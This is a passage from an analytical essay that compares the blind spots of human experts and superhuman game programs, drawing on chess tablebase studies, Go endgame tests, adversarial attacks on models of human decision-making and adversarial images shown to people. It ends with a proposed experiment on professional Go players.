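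These errors are severe and recur across many experts, but they seem to come more from the narrow task than from expertise. Satisfaction of search, in which a radiologist finds one abnormality and then misses another in the same image, is a more direct medical counterpart to the Einstellung effect. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the first discovery may draw attention to similar features, as a familiar move does in chess, but they note that researchers disagree about the mechanism. Bilalić and McLeod treat many everyday and professional biases as forms of the Einstellung effect, although the chess experiments don't establish that.

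### Warnings, practice and checklists

Bilalić and McLeod advise people to remember that they are prone to the Einstellung effect. The Radiological Society of North America's *Cognitive Biases in Diagnostic Radiology* similarly recommends awareness of one's own biases to prevent diagnostic errors. Neither supports the advice with a test. No controlled trial appears to have measured whether a general warning reduces the Einstellung effect in chess experts or inattentional blindness in radiologists.

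The available evidence gives little reason to think a warning would help much. The players in the smothered-mate experiment were told to find the shortest win, and all of them looked for a shorter mate after seeing the familiar one, but most did not find it. In the study of chiropractic students, those who knew about the original gorilla experiment were no better at noticing the gorillas. That comparison is weak, because the students received no warning just before the task and those who knew the study may have differed from the rest in other ways.

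Telling experts exactly what to look for works much better. Besides the test with a list of abnormalities, Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing routine readings missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. But such instructions help only with problems that somebody has already thought of.

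Practice can replace one fixed idea with another. Bilalić and colleagues describe a chess experiment, published by Pertti Saariluoma in 1990, in which a position contained a smothered mate and two shorter solutions. Ten of the 12 players missed both shorter solutions. Half the players then practised problems that used one of these solutions, and the other half practised problems that used the other. When they returned to the original position, both groups found the solution they had practised, but nearly everyone still overlooked the alternative.

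Hults and colleagues doubt that training can make people better at noticing the truly unexpected. Training may instead teach them to expect more things, which would still be useful. They suggest having a second person with a different task review the same image, since that person may be looking for what the first one ignores.

Greater skill did protect the chess players, and Bilalić and colleagues conclude that experts need more expertise to avoid inflexibility. But they compared different people at different levels instead of following the same players as they improved, and grandmasters may differ from candidate masters in talent as well as training. The advantage may also be specific to chess, because experience made no measurable difference among the radiologists who missed the breast mass.

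It is also unclear whether one demonstration corrects the error, as people assume it does for loops in Go. The surprised players in the eye-tracking study learned what they had missed, but there is no report of a later test on a new position with the same kind of trap. Meeting the trap once did not make the next problem easier. Players who had already seen the position with both mates averaged 78 seconds to find the shorter mate in the control position, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who saw it first. The slower players did not yet know they had missed anything, so the result shows only that the familiar idea kept distracting them after it had stopped working.

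### Positions built by hand

The chess experiments used positions that researchers designed or selected because they expected a familiar idea to mislead players. A small set of such positions can show that experts have a blind spot, but not how bad their worst one is. The effect varied widely even within this set. Candidate masters always found the best move in the easiest position but never found the shorter mate in the hardest. A larger and more systematic search might well find positions that mislead grandmasters just as reliably.

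The method also favours traps that people can already explain, because a researcher has to know both the familiar idea and the better alternative to build one. It would be unlikely to find a mistake that all strong players shared but nobody had recognised. The attack on KataGo required no such knowledge. Algorithms can also search for inputs that mislead people, but these experiments did not use such algorithms.

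The participants were given each position, so no opponent had to lead them into it from the start of a game. The experiments therefore show that blind spots exist, but not that anyone could build an exploit around them. In this respect they are closer to Lan and colleagues' altered Go positions than to the cyclic attack. The experiments also don't measure how often such positions arise in real games, where players have to notice for themselves that a position calls for special care.

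## Programs and experts checked against exact solutions

For the chess experiments, researchers picked a few positions where they expected a particular mistake. Solved positions allow a broader test. Once a computer has worked out how a position ends under perfect play, researchers can mark every move in it as right or wrong, whether a person or a program made it.

The largest collection of solved positions comes from chess endgames. A computer starts from every possible checkmate with a few pieces on the board and works backwards, labelling earlier positions as won, drawn or lost. The resulting tablebase now covers every position with up to seven pieces. In the main tablebase studies, a blunder is a move that turns a won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one, so a move that only delays a win does not count.

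### Strong play and perfect play in two small games

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with exact solutions. They call play superhuman if it is better than that of people or strong existing programs, and perfect if it is optimal in every legal position. But they report no games against people, and they trained the agents lightly, with 7,000 self-play games for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four, compared with 4.2 million in KataGo's main 2019 run. The study is better evidence of how self-play falls short of perfection than of what a superhuman agent gets wrong.

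In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid. Each move removes that square and every remaining square that is neither above it nor to its left. Whoever has to take the top left corner loses. The solver gives each position s a Grundy number:

g(s) = the smallest of 0, 1, 2, … that no position one move away has

If only the losing corner is left, the number is 0. A row of two squares can lead only to that position, so its number is 1. A row of three can lead to a position numbered 0 or 1, so its number is 2. A player who faces a 0 will lose against perfect play. From any other number, the winning moves are those that leave the opponent a 0.

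On a square board there is a simple way to do this. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, P, which leaves two arms of equal length:

```
P # # #         P # # #
# # # #         # . . .
# # # #   -->   # . . .
# # # #         # . . .
```

The first player then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other arm. Kong and colleagues print one game on a 9×9 board and one on a 10×10 board, and the agent follows this method throughout both.

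Rectangular boards have no such symmetry. On the 9×10 board, only two of the 90 possible first moves win, and on the 10×11 board only one of 110 does. The agent trained by self-play alone chose a losing first move in all 60 test games on each board. It kept making mistakes while the board was large and played reliably only once few squares were left.

The Connect Four agent had a similar weakness. Players drop discs into the seven columns of an upright grid, and the first to line up four of their own discs wins. The first player can force a win by starting in the middle column. On average, the agent first departed from the solver's choices within the first two moves.

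In one printed game, the agent played both sides and missed the solver's best moves on eight of 39 turns. According to the solver's scores, five of those misses, including the first move of the game, changed the result that perfect play would lead to. The other three changed only how soon a forced result would come, which counts as a miss in this study but wouldn't count as a blunder in the chess studies. The agent made no mistakes in the last 17 moves.

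Kong and colleagues then added supervision from the solver during training, using an extra loss term that penalised the policy network for giving the solver's best moves a low probability. They did not change the search or the training of the value network. The table gives the results. The random positions came from sequences of random legal moves.

| Game | Training | Games without a miss | Moves that matched the solver | Matches in random positions |
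|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 61% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 95% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 47% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 79% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 85% | 43 of 56 |

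Showing the Chomp network the last three positions instead of one, which another researcher had proposed for similar games, did not help.

The 10×11 result is the most relevant to blind spots. The agent played 60 flawless games against itself but still chose wrongly in six of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect play may never reach such positions, so the agent had little practice in them. An opponent who played differently might reach some of them.

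They also suspect that self-play corrupts its own training data. In Connect Four, the player in a theoretically lost position won in 117 of 814 cases because the opponent failed to keep the advantage. The value network would then learn that the lost position was good. This probably happens, but it doesn't explain the benefit of the extra supervision, since agents trained with that supervision won from lost positions slightly more often, in 150 of 863 cases.

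### Chess and Go programs in solved endgames

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, is a better test of superhuman play. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested it on every three- and four-piece endgame position where a blunder was possible, except in trivial types of endgame. Without search, its strong network blundered in about one in 430 of the 20.6 million four-piece positions. With a search of 400 simulations (roughly the same as visits), it blundered in 714 of them, or about one in 29,000. It made no mistakes with three pieces.

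The remaining errors were mostly in harder positions. Haque and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of moves to checkmate, which is how far ahead a player would have to look to see the result. In queen-against-rook endgames, the network alone sometimes blundered even when mate was close. Adding a small search corrected all of those errors and left only some in positions where mate was far away. The network also did worse at distances from mate that were rare among the positions. This is consistent with a shortage of training examples, but the researchers counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games.

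Some errors did look easy to avoid. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, also tested Stockfish, a leading program with a different design, on endgames in which White has two strong pieces and Black has only a pawn. They note that people rarely miss a chance to capture that last pawn. When White had a queen and a rook, 87% of the mistakes by Stockfish's network came in positions where White was attacking the pawn, compared with 58% of its correct moves. By a rough calculation from these figures, the network was about five times as likely to blunder when the pawn was under attack as when it was not.

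Leela's network did not share this tendency, and Stockfish's did not have it in most other endgames. Both programs were playing without search. Sadmine and colleagues retested four endgames with a search of 400 positions, and the mistakes fell sharply, but the four did not include the one with the queen and rook. The tendency looks more like a quirk of one network than like KataGo's trouble with loops, which persists under deep search and appears in several programs.

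*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a forced checkmate that Leela missed even after examining over a million positions, because its network gave the right moves too little weight. Zhou and Riis say that a traditional chess program, which searches more evenly, would typically find such a mate almost instantly.

*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) compares AlphaZero's predictions with the true value of every legal position in tic-tac-toe. Even in this simple game, the value network sometimes predicted a loss with near certainty in a won position. Its errors were concentrated in positions that training had rarely or never reached. In one case, the policy picked the winning move while the value network predicted defeat.

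Exact tests are harder in Go because the board fills up instead of emptying. *Analysing KataGo* describes a test on 22 endgame puzzles that split into small independent fights, so a solver can evaluate each fight separately and combine the results. White can win each puzzle by half a point. A strong KataGo network with 100 visits chose a winning move 74% of the time. More search raised the success rate at first but then lowered it. In one puzzle, KataGo switched between three losing moves and never chose the only winning one, even with more than 200,000 visits. It estimated White's chance of winning at below 40%, when the true value was 100%.

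*Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo also played against the solver from 120 positions it should have won, and lost 11 of the games. According to the paper, KataGo captures too often, even when another move is worth slightly more. The margins are tiny and many of the puzzles are hard, so strong human players might fail them too, but the study did not test any.

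### Which chess positions make people blunder

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to judge human moves. They took positions with at most six pieces from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They left out lost positions, where no blunder is possible, and were left with 24.6 million amateur moves and 880,000 by top players. The amateurs each had three minutes for the whole game.

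They measured the danger of a position by its blunder potential, β, which is the number of blunders available divided by the number of legal moves. A player who moved at random would blunder with probability β. Real players do much better, and a simple formula roughly fits their results:

probability of a blunder = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The parameter c is how many times more likely a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. The best-fitting value was about 15 for amateurs and 100 for top players. If 10 of 20 legal moves are blunders, the formula gives amateurs a 6% chance of blundering and top players a 1% chance. If 18 of the 20 are blunders, the chances rise to 38% and 8%.

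The difficulty of a position affected the error rate more than the player's skill did. Among amateurs rated between 1,200 and 1,800, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 changed the error rate more than a 600-point difference in rating did. Top players rated 2,700 blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1,200 did in positions with a potential of 0.3.

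Anderson and colleagues also trained models to predict blunders, using a set of moves of which half were blunders. A model given measures of the position's difficulty classified 75% of the moves correctly, compared with 55% for one given only the players' ratings and 53% for one given only the time left. Adding ratings or time to the difficulty measures did not improve accuracy. When the researchers compared players in exactly the same position, ratings were more useful, with an average accuracy of 62%.

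People were worse than the model at predicting these errors. In an online quiz, 720 participants saw pairs of positions and guessed in which one the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time. The model was right 79% of the time, mainly by using the blunder potential. But a tablebase calculates that number, so the model had exact information that the participants lacked.

The blunder rate rose steeply when players had less than about ten seconds left, but otherwise changed little with the time remaining. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position, probably because they think longer when they are unsure. We therefore can't tell from these records whether more thought would have corrected a particular mistake.

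In several of the most common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues call these positions skill-anomalous. In each example they give, the player had a forced win and could at worst end up with a draw, so a deliberate gamble doesn't explain the mistake. The stronger players may have been applying a rule that weaker players did not know, much as in the Einstellung effect, but the study did not test any explanation. Because the players were all amateurs in very fast games, it also doesn't establish that masters would make the same mistakes with time to think.

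Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, studied about 227 million endgame choices by nearly a quarter of a million experienced players on another server, Lichess. They treated a move as more complex if the checkmate that followed was further away or if the opponent had more possible replies. Players were less likely to choose a winning move the more complex it was, and more likely to choose a losing move the more complex it was. An earlier version of the paper also reports that skill and time both reduce the effect of complexity.

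The pattern of choices suggests that these errors may come from satisficing, in which players examine moves one at a time and stop at the first that seems good enough. Suppose a position has two winning moves and one becomes harder to evaluate. If players compared every move they considered and picked the best, their noisier judgement of the harder move would sometimes lead them to overrate it, and they would choose the other winning move less often. They chose it more often. Salant and Spenkuch could statistically reject the comparison model for over 80% of the players with at least 1,000 recorded choices. Stopping early could also explain why many chess experts in the laboratory settled for the familiar checkmate, though they did look for a shorter one.

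### Professional Go judged by KataGo

No exact solution exists for ordinary positions on a full Go board, so Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo as the judge. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, covering only the first 60 moves of each game. Their measure of quality is

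quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

A player who chose KataGo's move, as professionals did about 40% of the time, therefore scores 100%.

The quality of professional Go play barely changed from 1950 until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and then improved markedly. The first move in each game that departed from all earlier games improved by about 1.1 percentage points on average, and the other moves by about 0.6. Copying does not fully explain the improvement, because it also appeared in moves that differed from KataGo's choice and in positions too far into the game for players to have memorised.

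If KataGo's evaluations are broadly right, professionals had shared some errors for decades without exposing them in one another's play, as can happen to a program in self-play. Experts also seem able to correct such errors within a few years once a stronger player shows them better play. The averages don't show which moves were at fault, though, or whether players made a few large mistakes or many small ones.

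KataGo's evaluations can also be wrong. Its trouble with loops probably matters little here, since large loops seldom form in the first 60 moves. But early versions misplayed the Flying Dagger opening, and KataGo may misjudge other openings in ways nobody has noticed. The measure counts any mistake that professionals share with KataGo as good play, and if they have picked up a mistaken preference from programs since 2016, it records the change as an improvement. Leaving out the moves that match KataGo's choice doesn't solve this, because KataGo still evaluates the rest.

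### Difficult positions or rare structures

In solved endgames, the errors of people and programs look more alike than the cyclic attack suggests. People blunder more often when the share of losing moves is larger and when the consequences are further ahead. When Leela searches, its mistakes occur in positions where the result is many moves away. Neither people's errors nor Leela's occur mainly in positions that look easy.

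But a rare blind spot would barely change such averages. Suppose a player who blunders in 1% of positions also fails every time in one structure that occurs once in 10,000. The overall rate rises only to about 1.01%. Researchers would notice the structure only if they already suspected it and examined it separately, or if an opponent trained to exploit the player kept steering games towards it. Anderson and colleagues found the skill-anomalous positions by looking at single positions that had occurred thousands of times, which would have excluded a structure as rare as KataGo's loops.

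Blunder potential is also a limited measure of difficulty. The solver finds one winning first move out of 81 on a 9×9 Chomp board and two out of 90 on a 9×10 board, so both openings have extremely high blunder potential. Yet the agent solved the square board, where a simple pattern works, and failed on the rectangular one. The measure doesn't capture whether a position contains a regularity that makes it easy for one kind of player and hard for another, and a difference in kind might well appear in such positions.

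The two studies also sampled positions differently. Haque and colleagues tested Leela on almost every possible position, including many that no sensible game would produce. Anderson and colleagues had only the positions that people reached, and the most common ones counted most. The Leela results are therefore more likely than the human results to include failures in strange positions.

### Do people and programs fail on the same positions?

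Two players could have the same error rate, and even the same relation between errors and difficulty, while failing on entirely different positions. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, propose a measure called error consistency to detect this. It compares how often two agents are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

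Suppose an expert and a program each choose a move in the same 100 solved positions, with these invented results:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 78 | 2 |
| Expert wrong | 12 | 8 |

The expert is right in 80 of 100 positions and the program in 90. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. They agree in 86 positions, so κ = (0.86 − 0.74) / 0.26, or about 0.46, which means they tend to fail on the same positions. If they had both been wrong in only two positions, κ would be 0 despite 74% agreement.

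Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image recognition. They showed people and neural networks pictures of objects with the shape of one thing and the texture of another. The average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and a standard convolutional network. It was 0.71 between that network and one designed to imitate primate vision. The networks therefore made much the same mistakes as each other, and largely different ones from people. The researchers conclude that the networks and people were probably using different strategies. Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of a shared strategy, since two agents can fail on the same items for different reasons.

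No study appears to have applied error consistency to expert players and superhuman programs. The closest work may be *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), which compares human chess moves with those of a program weakened to human strength in the same positions, using a stronger program to judge both. It does not test a superhuman player or check moves against an exact solution.

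The measure is also hard to use with a superhuman program, because the program so rarely errs. If the expert in the example were still right in 80 positions and the program in 99, κ could not exceed about 0.08, even if the expert also made the program's only mistake. A low value would then reflect the gap in strength, not a difference in kind. Researchers would have to choose positions that are hard for both, or limit the program's search until it made enough mistakes.

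Existing data would be enough for a first attempt. Many of the endgame positions that Anderson and colleagues studied occurred thousands of times, so the human blunder rate in each is well established, and Leela could play the same positions with little or no search. The skill-anomalous positions, where stronger human players blunder more often, would be the most interesting. If Leela's networks also failed there more often as training made them stronger, a program and human players would share an error that becomes more frequent with skill.

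## Using algorithms to search for human weaknesses

Researchers found the Go programs' blind spots by training opponents to exploit the programs. Nobody could train an opponent against a human professional in the same way.

### A million games against one person

The adversary needed about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo. Even at six minutes a game, a person playing eight hours a day would need 34 years to play that many. Unlike the frozen copies, the person would also remember the games and change their play.

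In the online discussion where Wu explained the trouble with loops, one participant argued that people had not simply outplayed KataGo, since finding the exploit had taken so much computation. The participant imagined an attacker training a program to find flaws in the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's play by querying a simulator of him millions of times. The attacker might then beat the real Carlsen, but the participant thought it borderline whether that would count as the attacker's own win.

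The example also shows how little we know about human weaknesses, because no such simulator exists. The lack of known exploits is weak evidence against a blind spot if the search was unlikely to find one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that professionals have a blind spot as bad as KataGo's. If past opponents had a 95% chance of finding it, their failure should lower the estimate to about 5%. If they had a 2% chance, the estimate should fall only to 49.5%.

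Professionals have prize money at stake and search for each other's weaknesses, often with strong programs. But they look for good moves, which is a poor way to find an exploit like the cyclic attack, because most of its moves are bad.

The usual reply is that people learn from a loss. Another participant in the discussion said they would happily study Carlsen's games with a computer and play any refutation it found. A third answered that if Carlsen kept playing the opening, he probably had a counter ready for a more important game. An exploit that works only once is less dangerous than one that works a thousand times, but an expert who adapts after the first loss may still have had a blind spot before it. The comparison with KataGo is also uneven, because its developers could retrain it between games too.

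### Attacking a model of human choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, found a partial way around the problem of access. They judged that people respond too slowly to complete the number of trials needed to train an adversary on them directly, so they recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from the earlier ones. They froze this model and trained an adversary to steer its choices. Then they tested the adversary on new volunteers recruited online.

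| Task | People behind the model | People tested | What the adversary controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | When each square would pay a reward | People chose the adversary's preferred square 70% of the time |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | The order of the signals | 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 in random order |
| Investing money with a partner | 232 | 209 | How much money the partner returned | The adversary earned more than a partner who returned random amounts |

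In the first task, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so one might naively expect people to choose each about half the time. In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding the target square often. Once the simulated player had settled on that square, the adversary used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it and see them. Some simulated players tended to return to the target square after trying the other one without success, and the adversary then put a reward on the square they had just left.

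These tactics depended on the victim. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and it steered the algorithm to the preferred square 73% of the time. It succeeded only 58% of the time against the model of human choice, and the adversary trained on the human model succeeded only 55% of the time against Q-learning. The KataGo adversary also did much worse against programs it had not trained on.

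In the second task, people had to press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one. The common signal appeared in 90% of the 350 trials. The adversary placed more of the rare signals near the end, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people would not become alert. It did this without seeing how any individual responded.

The third task had ten rounds. In each, the investor received 20 units and could send some to the partner. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the partner decided how much to return. The adversary played the partner. It repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The researchers also trained a version to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap when it played with 155 other volunteers.

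All three adversaries changed what people did, but it is less clear that they exposed blind spots. A volunteer who sees rewards mostly on one square has good reason to prefer it, because the adversary has rigged the evidence. KataGo, by contrast, misjudged the loop even though it had complete information about the board. The extra key presses are more clearly mistakes, but the adversary produced only about a quarter more of them than random signals did.

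A better model of the volunteers might have produced stronger attacks, because this one had learned from ordinary behaviour and may have predicted people poorly in the unusual situations that the adversary created. In the first task, the adversary steered the model to the preferred square 76% of the time, six percentage points more often than it steered people, although the researchers note that the two groups of volunteers may have differed.

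Later work builds on both parts of this method. *Attractor Inversion* replaces the model of human choice with a simpler one whose behaviour researchers can map. It concludes that the adversary changes the preference that the simulated person drifts towards when no rewards arrive, rather than manipulating choices one at a time. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) tests language models on versions of the first and third tasks, so researchers could in principle compare them with people under the same attack.

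### Pictures altered to mislead

Neural networks that recognise images are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake. A typical one is a photograph with slight changes to many of its pixels. The attacker usually calculates the changes from the network's weights, which is impossible with a brain. But changes that fool one network often fool others that the attacker has never seen, so they might also affect people.

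Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people. They added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred the image roughly as the eye does, then calculated changes to the pictures that would mislead all ten at once. People saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept the amount of distortion the same but almost never misled the two networks they used for testing.

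People made more mistakes with the adversarial pictures than with the controls, though the effect was weaker for spiders and snakes than for vegetables and animals that were not frightening. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they had to call a picture of an aeroplane a cat or a dog, when the picture contained changes that made networks classify it as a dog. They chose the label that the changes favoured more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see.

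With unlimited time, people were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. People may be more robust because the brain sends information back and forth between its visual areas, while these networks pass it in only one direction. Or people may still be highly vulnerable, but to changes that nobody can calculate from such networks. The second explanation is the argument from unequal access again, and the experiment can't rule it out.

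In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if both clearly showed an omelette. In three such experiments, with nearly 400 participants each, participants showed a consistent bias towards the version that networks also rated as more cat-like. The bias appeared even when no pixel value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

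The bias was small. In one of these experiments, people agreed with the attack in 52% of trials with the smallest changes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A network not used to calculate the changes agreed in 85.3%. People also made few mistakes when naming the object in a single altered picture. The changes therefore nudged people's judgement when the choice was nearly arbitrary, without making them see the wrong thing.

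Some researchers doubt that people and networks respond to the same features at all. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, re-examined earlier evidence that people can guess the labels networks give to adversarial images. They found that agreement dropped to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and labels, and that people may have been making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. This objection applies less to the omelette experiment, where participants gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on the question, but it is a good reason to distrust results that depend on a few handpicked images.

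Much larger effects came from networks that had undergone adversarial training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to calculate changes and showed the results to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each. They limited the total size of the changes, δ, by

‖δ‖ = √(sum of the squared changes to all pixel values) ≤ 30

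where each value runs from 0 to 1. Two ordinary photographs in the collection typically differ by about 130 on this measure. If a change of 30 were spread evenly, it would alter each value by about 8% of the full range.

At that limit, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers targeted one of nine categories, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made using an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. Results differed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, the longest tested.

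Human vision looked stable against changes of this size when researchers used ordinary networks to search for weaknesses, but a search using a better model of human vision turned up changes that disrupted it. Gaziv and colleagues therefore regard their figures as lower bounds. Experts at Go or chess might likewise look robust only until someone has a better model of how they think.

They also made the comparison between people and networks fairer than most studies do. They couldn't use the inner workings of a human brain to calculate an attack, so they compared people with a second, separately trained network of the same type, whose inner workings the attack hadn't used either. People needed changes about twice as large as this network did to be disrupted as much. In this test, therefore, people and adversarially trained networks differed only in degree.

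It is harder to say that the people were wrong, because if the changes make a picture of a dog look like a cat, "cat" may be the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues relied on people with unlimited time to establish what a picture showed, and they acknowledge that this standard would not work for attacks meant to fool such people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a picture of a house that both a robust network and human observers overwhelmingly classified as a road after an attack. The changes stayed within a limit used in standard tests, where researchers assume that changes this small do not alter what people see. This problem does not arise in Go, because the rules determine whether a group can survive, whatever the players think.

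### Grandmasters against a program tuned to beat people

Most of the participants in these studies were members of the public. Everyone has practised recognising dogs for years, but the tests usually allowed less than a second for it. The tasks with rewards and key presses required no special skill. We can therefore learn little from these studies about experts working in their own field with time to think.

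Odds chess offers some evidence about human weaknesses. The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero run bots that start a game without a knight, a rook or even the queen. Such a bot can win only if its opponent makes mistakes, so its developers try to make those mistakes more likely.

Kaufman (2025), a grandmaster who helps to run the bots, explained in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that searching too deeply makes them play worse. A bot that does so evaluates every move as losing and picks the one that would last longest against a perfect opponent. The developers therefore limit the search, so that the bot will try moves that people are likely to misjudge. They chose the limit by testing against programs trained to play like grandmasters in fast games, much as Dezfouli and colleagues used a model of their volunteers. A limit of 15,000 positions worked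 best in these tests, and they settled on 20,000 to be safe. When they raised it to 30,000, results against real people seemed to improve. Kaufman did not know why, but the programs, though useful, evidently did not imitate grandmasters exactly.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, introduced a more direct way to play for mistakes. The bot searches its own moves normally. At the opponent's turns, it searches normally for only N visits, then freezes the distribution and draws all further replies from it:

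probability of reply a = visits to a during the first N visits / N

The bot can then look further ahead when choosing its own moves while still modelling its opponent as making the errors of a shallow search. The adversary in Go modelled KataGo's replies similarly. In games without a queen against a fixed opponent, ordinary search won 35% at 800 positions a move and only 25% at 20,000, while the new method won 58% at 800 and 82% at 20,000. Against people online, the new method added about 150 rating points.

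Specialised training seems to have helped as well. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), grandmaster David Navara played a general-purpose network that started without a knight in March 2024, and won six games, lost two and drew two. That December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, faced a network trained for odds games and won one game, lost six and drew seven. The following May, The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, had lost a series of blitz games to the knight-odds bot 14–2.

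Time to think made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which club players and masters had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the bot played quickly and without a rook. The bot won 18, drew eight and lost five, for a performance rating of about 2,320. In blitz against elite grandmasters, its performance rating had been about 2,910. The drop of roughly 600 points is somewhat larger than the 500 points by which people are usually estimated to improve at the slower speed. The comparison is rough because the two groups of players were so different.

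Games against the bots also test the claim that people change after one loss. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a contest in which the bot gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 blitz games at the slowest speed allowed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20–14, after losing on the first day. The runner-up scored 25–32. Xiong thought that earlier practice against similar bots had helped. Kaufman recalls that another grandmaster needed nearly forty games to beat the knight-odds bot once. Experts can therefore adapt, but in these games it took far more than one defeat.

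That may be because there was no single trick to learn. The Leela Chess Zero project attributes the losses in Jerusalem to complicated tactics that masters can usually spot if they have enough time. Wang and colleagues also required their own adversary to win without being a good player, and the bot fails that test because it is far stronger than its opponents. These games show that developers can tune a program to draw more mistakes out of experts, but they don't reveal a class of positions that experts consistently misjudge and that a weak player could use against them.

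### A comparison that would be fair to both sides

Researchers could run a fair test by denying the attacker unlimited access to either victim. Professional Go would suit this well, because Shin and colleagues' collection of moves implies that records of nearly 100,000 professional games exist. One possible design is:

| | Professionals | Go programs |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may study | 90,000 recorded games by many players | 90,000 recorded games by several separately trained programs |
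| What the attacker trains against | A network that imitates those players | A network that imitates those programs |
| Compute for the attack | The same fixed amount | The same fixed amount |
| First test | One game against each of 60 players | 60 games, with every program frozen |
| Later tests | Nine more games, with time to study the losses | Nine more rounds, with retraining on the lost games |

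The two imitations would have to predict unseen moves about equally well. Otherwise, an attack might fail against professionals only because their imitation was less accurate. The programs should play both at full strength and with their search reduced until they play ordinary games about as well as the professionals. This would help separate the effect of strength from any difference in the kind of mistake.

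Each victim should also face a control opponent that is as weak as the adversary in ordinary play but has not been trained to exploit opponents. An adversary that won only by playing better Go would not reveal a blind spot. Exact solutions, or long analysis of the decisive positions by several programs and strong players, could show which moves were wrong. Researchers should also give amateurs the same positions, without telling them where the danger lies, to check whether weaker players avoid the mistake.

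Even a low success rate would be important. The adversary trained against KataGo won only 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo. In the discussion with Wu, a member of the team that trained it calculated that a player would normally have to be in the world's top 250 to score as well against the top-ranked human. If an attack on professionals had a true success rate of 5%, 59 first games would give a 95% chance of at least one win. One win could still be an accident, so the researchers would need to repeat any promising attack on new players.

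If the adversary beat the frozen programs but no professionals in the first games, and the two imitations were equally accurate, the case for a difference in kind would be much stronger. If it beat both at first and only the professionals recovered in later games, the main difference would be in how they learn. Retraining a program on a handful of defeats might help very little, and that result would quantify Wu's impression that people need far fewer examples.

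The memory rule would be the hardest to enforce. Go professionals talk to each other and study each other's games, so news of a strange defeat could reach the remaining players within hours. All 60 would have to play their first game at the same time.

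## Whether these failures show a missing world model

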